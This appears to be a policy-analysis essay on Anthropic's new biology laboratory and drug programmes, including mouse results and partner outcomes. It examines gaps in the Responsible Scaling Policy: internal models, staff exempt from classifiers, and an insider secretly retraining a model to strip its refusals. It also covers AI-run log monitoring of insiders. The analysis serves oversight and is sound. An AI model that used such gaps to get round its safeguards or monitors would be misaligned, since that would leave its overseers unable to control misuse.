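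Mithril's two projects are now among Anthropic's first internal drug programmes. They aim to treat LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy, rare inherited diseases that break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. The proposed treatment is an antibody with one binding site for the muscle cell and another for the surrounding tissue, so that it can connect the two.

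Mithril went from the idea to a first mouse experiment for the LAMA2 disease in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose did about twice as well as untreated mice on grip strength and some other measures of muscle force. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a survival gap at least this large in the drug's favour about one time in seven. The gain in strength is encouraging, but the experiment had too few mice to prove much about survival. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that Anthropic expects a human trial at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

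### Results from six partners

In the same announcement, Anthropic published results from work with six other organisations, which 龙 describes in detail:

| Partner | What it used Claude for | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning genetic instructions for CAR-T, a cancer treatment made from immune cells | One design was about 70% shorter and gave cells about ten times as many receptors | Cells in the laboratory |
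| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies against food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month; of the 20 found to strip the allergy antibody IgE from cells, 3 beat the standard drug | Early laboratory screening |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving candidate drug molecules | About 1,010 variants in ten weeks; the best bound more than ten times as tightly | Laboratory tests |
| Enveda | Checking 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, and 7 more | Paperwork |
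| The Column Group | Judging which targets are worth pursuing | Assessed 45 pairs of targets and diseases | Planning |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysing plans for early human trials | A first analysis from one prompt, which usually takes people days | Trial planning |

Liu cautions that these results come mainly from Anthropic's collaborations with companies and do not show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in trials. A molecule that binds its target ten times as tightly may still be toxic or ineffective.

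Some of the clearest time savings came from work with no obvious use in weapons. Enveda cut human review time from more than 25 hours to under three, and Claude took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would have taken a person about three months. Mithril used Claude mostly to coordinate other people's experiments. Strict biology safeguards need not slow this work if the classifiers can recognise it as harmless. But the antibody and CAR-T projects depend on molecular design, where the public version of Fable still falls back to a weaker model.

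### Reactions to the laboratory

The news of the laboratory came at an awkward time. Reuters pointed out that in the previous two weeks some of Anthropic's own researchers had warned of human extinction, the company had published its cases of possible weapons research, and Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development. George Pearkes wrote on Bluesky, "Looking forward to all sorts of people being very chill about this" (quoted by LampLighter, 2026, in *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab as It Ramps AI Drug Program*, on the discussion site Drudge Retort).

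In *Anthropic's Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount*, published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) contrasted the laboratory with the same warnings, but she dismissed them as "hysteria" and called the laboratory a fascinating development. Someone who takes the warnings seriously has more reason than she does to be uneasy about the laboratory.

Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that his group was "always balancing" making the models better for medicine with limiting the risk when Anthropic deploys them. He did not say who decides when the two aims conflict. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said Anthropic wants to make progress against neglected diseases before its staff and the public lose faith that AI justifies the loss of jobs and possibly of lives.

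### What the policy covers directly

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not mention acquisitions, in-house laboratories or drug research. Its rules on weapons cover AI models. If results from the wet lab made the next version of Claude better at virology, Anthropic would have to keep its ASL-3 protections on that version and assess it in the next Risk Report after release. If the new version were significantly more capable than every model Anthropic had already analysed, the company would have to publish an analysis of its risks without waiting for the next report.

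These rules therefore cover one important product of the laboratory, a better public model. They would apply equally if Coefficient's staff had improved the model using only computers.

### What it covers only by implication

The weapons thresholds refer to "AI systems", not only to general models like Claude. A specialised protein-design model built by Coefficient's former staff would therefore count if it gave someone enough help. But the threshold for novel weapons requires a system to be able to replace a leading specialist at every stage. A model that only designs molecules could hardly do that, even if it became dangerous when someone used it with Claude.

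If Anthropic kept such a model for its own use, a Risk Report would not normally have to include it, because biological risk alone does not bring an internal model into scope. But Anthropic says the reports will always include internal models it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", and it does not limit this to AI research. Anthropic has to assess every model in a Risk Report for all kinds of threat, including biological weapons. An internal model that ran a big programme of robot experiments by itself should therefore appear in a Risk Report, but a model with equally dangerous knowledge of biology might not if humans supervised the same work.

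Staff use of models without the public filters is the most important case. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, models for internal use did not need to pass the intensive tests required for public products, but Anthropic had to control access to them and monitor their use. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that text. Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections, which include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. Employees could count as trusted users, but the passage doesn't mention them.

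The policy addresses dangerous employees in its recommendations to the whole industry for models that can automate research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such models should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. The developer would have to account for internal tools that are less restricted than public products. It would probably also need an internal usage policy, and controls that even the chief executive could not easily get around.

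Neither weapons threshold comes with a recommendation like this. The recommendations for known weapons are about people who use a company's products or steal its weights. For novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendations also cover unauthorised access to models and unauthorised changes to them. This addition would apply to an employee who secretly retrained a model to remove its refusals, but not to one who had permission to use an unfiltered model and asked it for help with a weapon.

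This gap is strange because Anthropic's own tests suggest that current models give the most dangerous help to trained biologists, and the company will hire more of them as its biology programme grows. Almost all of them will be harmless, but the anthrax letters may well have come from a trusted insider.

The recommendation about insiders may already be relevant, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. But the recommendation is advice to the industry. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. Training Claude on laboratory results would presumably count as AI development, but a biologist asking Claude how to run an experiment probably would not.

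That threshold covers research in any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development or robotics. But for now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it says is easier to measure.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has to review "major contracts" for consistency with the policy, and these might include acquisitions. The policy's only example is a deployment partnership, in which another company makes Anthropic's models available. The Coefficient Bio purchase, worth about $400 million, is a major contract in the ordinary sense, and the Novo Nordisk agreement might be one too. But the officer also decides how to interpret the policy, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a review of any of these deals.

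### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic says in the RSP's introduction that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, and it may well have strict internal rules for its laboratory that the RSP does not include. But the public cannot tell which models its biologists use, whether classifiers check their requests, or whether anyone reviews the records.

The setting that caused the contractor gap was meant for internal use, so Anthropic's own biologists may have had it too. The company does not appear to have explained what they use now.

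Anthropic has limited which model it uses in some of its own biology research, but not all, and it has not published a rule for deciding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Anthropic took precautions in its August protein-design experiment. It did not use its most capable model, and it had two outside laboratories test the results. A few weeks later, according to Deutscher, it evaluated Mythos 5.1 on a similar task. Half of the 12 molecules the model proposed worked, although with so few the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

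Anthropic also does not appear to have disclosed what the laboratory handles. Live viruses are far more dangerous than purified proteins or harmless bacteria, but nothing in the descriptions of the laboratory's work suggests that it uses dangerous germs. Reuters reported a job advertisement for an expert in characterising proteins and nucleic acids, which points to routine biochemistry.

Anthropic could answer most of these questions by publishing a short statement, with sensitive details removed, that gives the information about its own laboratory that it asks applicants to its verification programme to provide about theirs. People could then judge whether Anthropic holds its own scientists to the standard it sets for others. Anthropic could also state whether visiting researchers, whom 龙 reports it is recruiting, go through the same checks.

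### The ordinary rules for laboratories

Anthropic's laboratory also has to obey the laws that apply to other biology laboratories. These include federal, state and local rules on laboratory procedures, the storage and disposal of hazardous materials, emissions into air and water, and employee safety, according to a biotech company's filing on CapEdge, a website that collects such documents. In its prospectus, Anthropic listed laboratory safety and compliance among the risks of its life sciences work, 刘 reports.

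The Federal Select Agent Program sets stricter rules for the most dangerous materials. A laboratory must register with the government before it can keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or other listed germs, or more than set amounts of some toxins. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health call for a biosafety committee to review much genetic engineering, but they generally bind only institutions that receive the agency's funding. Many private companies follow them voluntarily.

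These laws are stronger than the RSP in that Anthropic cannot rewrite them. But they mostly control materials and working conditions, not the advice a scientist gets from an AI model, and a newly designed toxin might not be on any list of controlled materials.

Outside laboratories provide another check. Each of the 11 that worked for Mithril could see what it had been asked to do and could have questioned or refused a strange order. When Anthropic moves experiments into its own building to save time, fewer people outside the company can notice if something is wrong.
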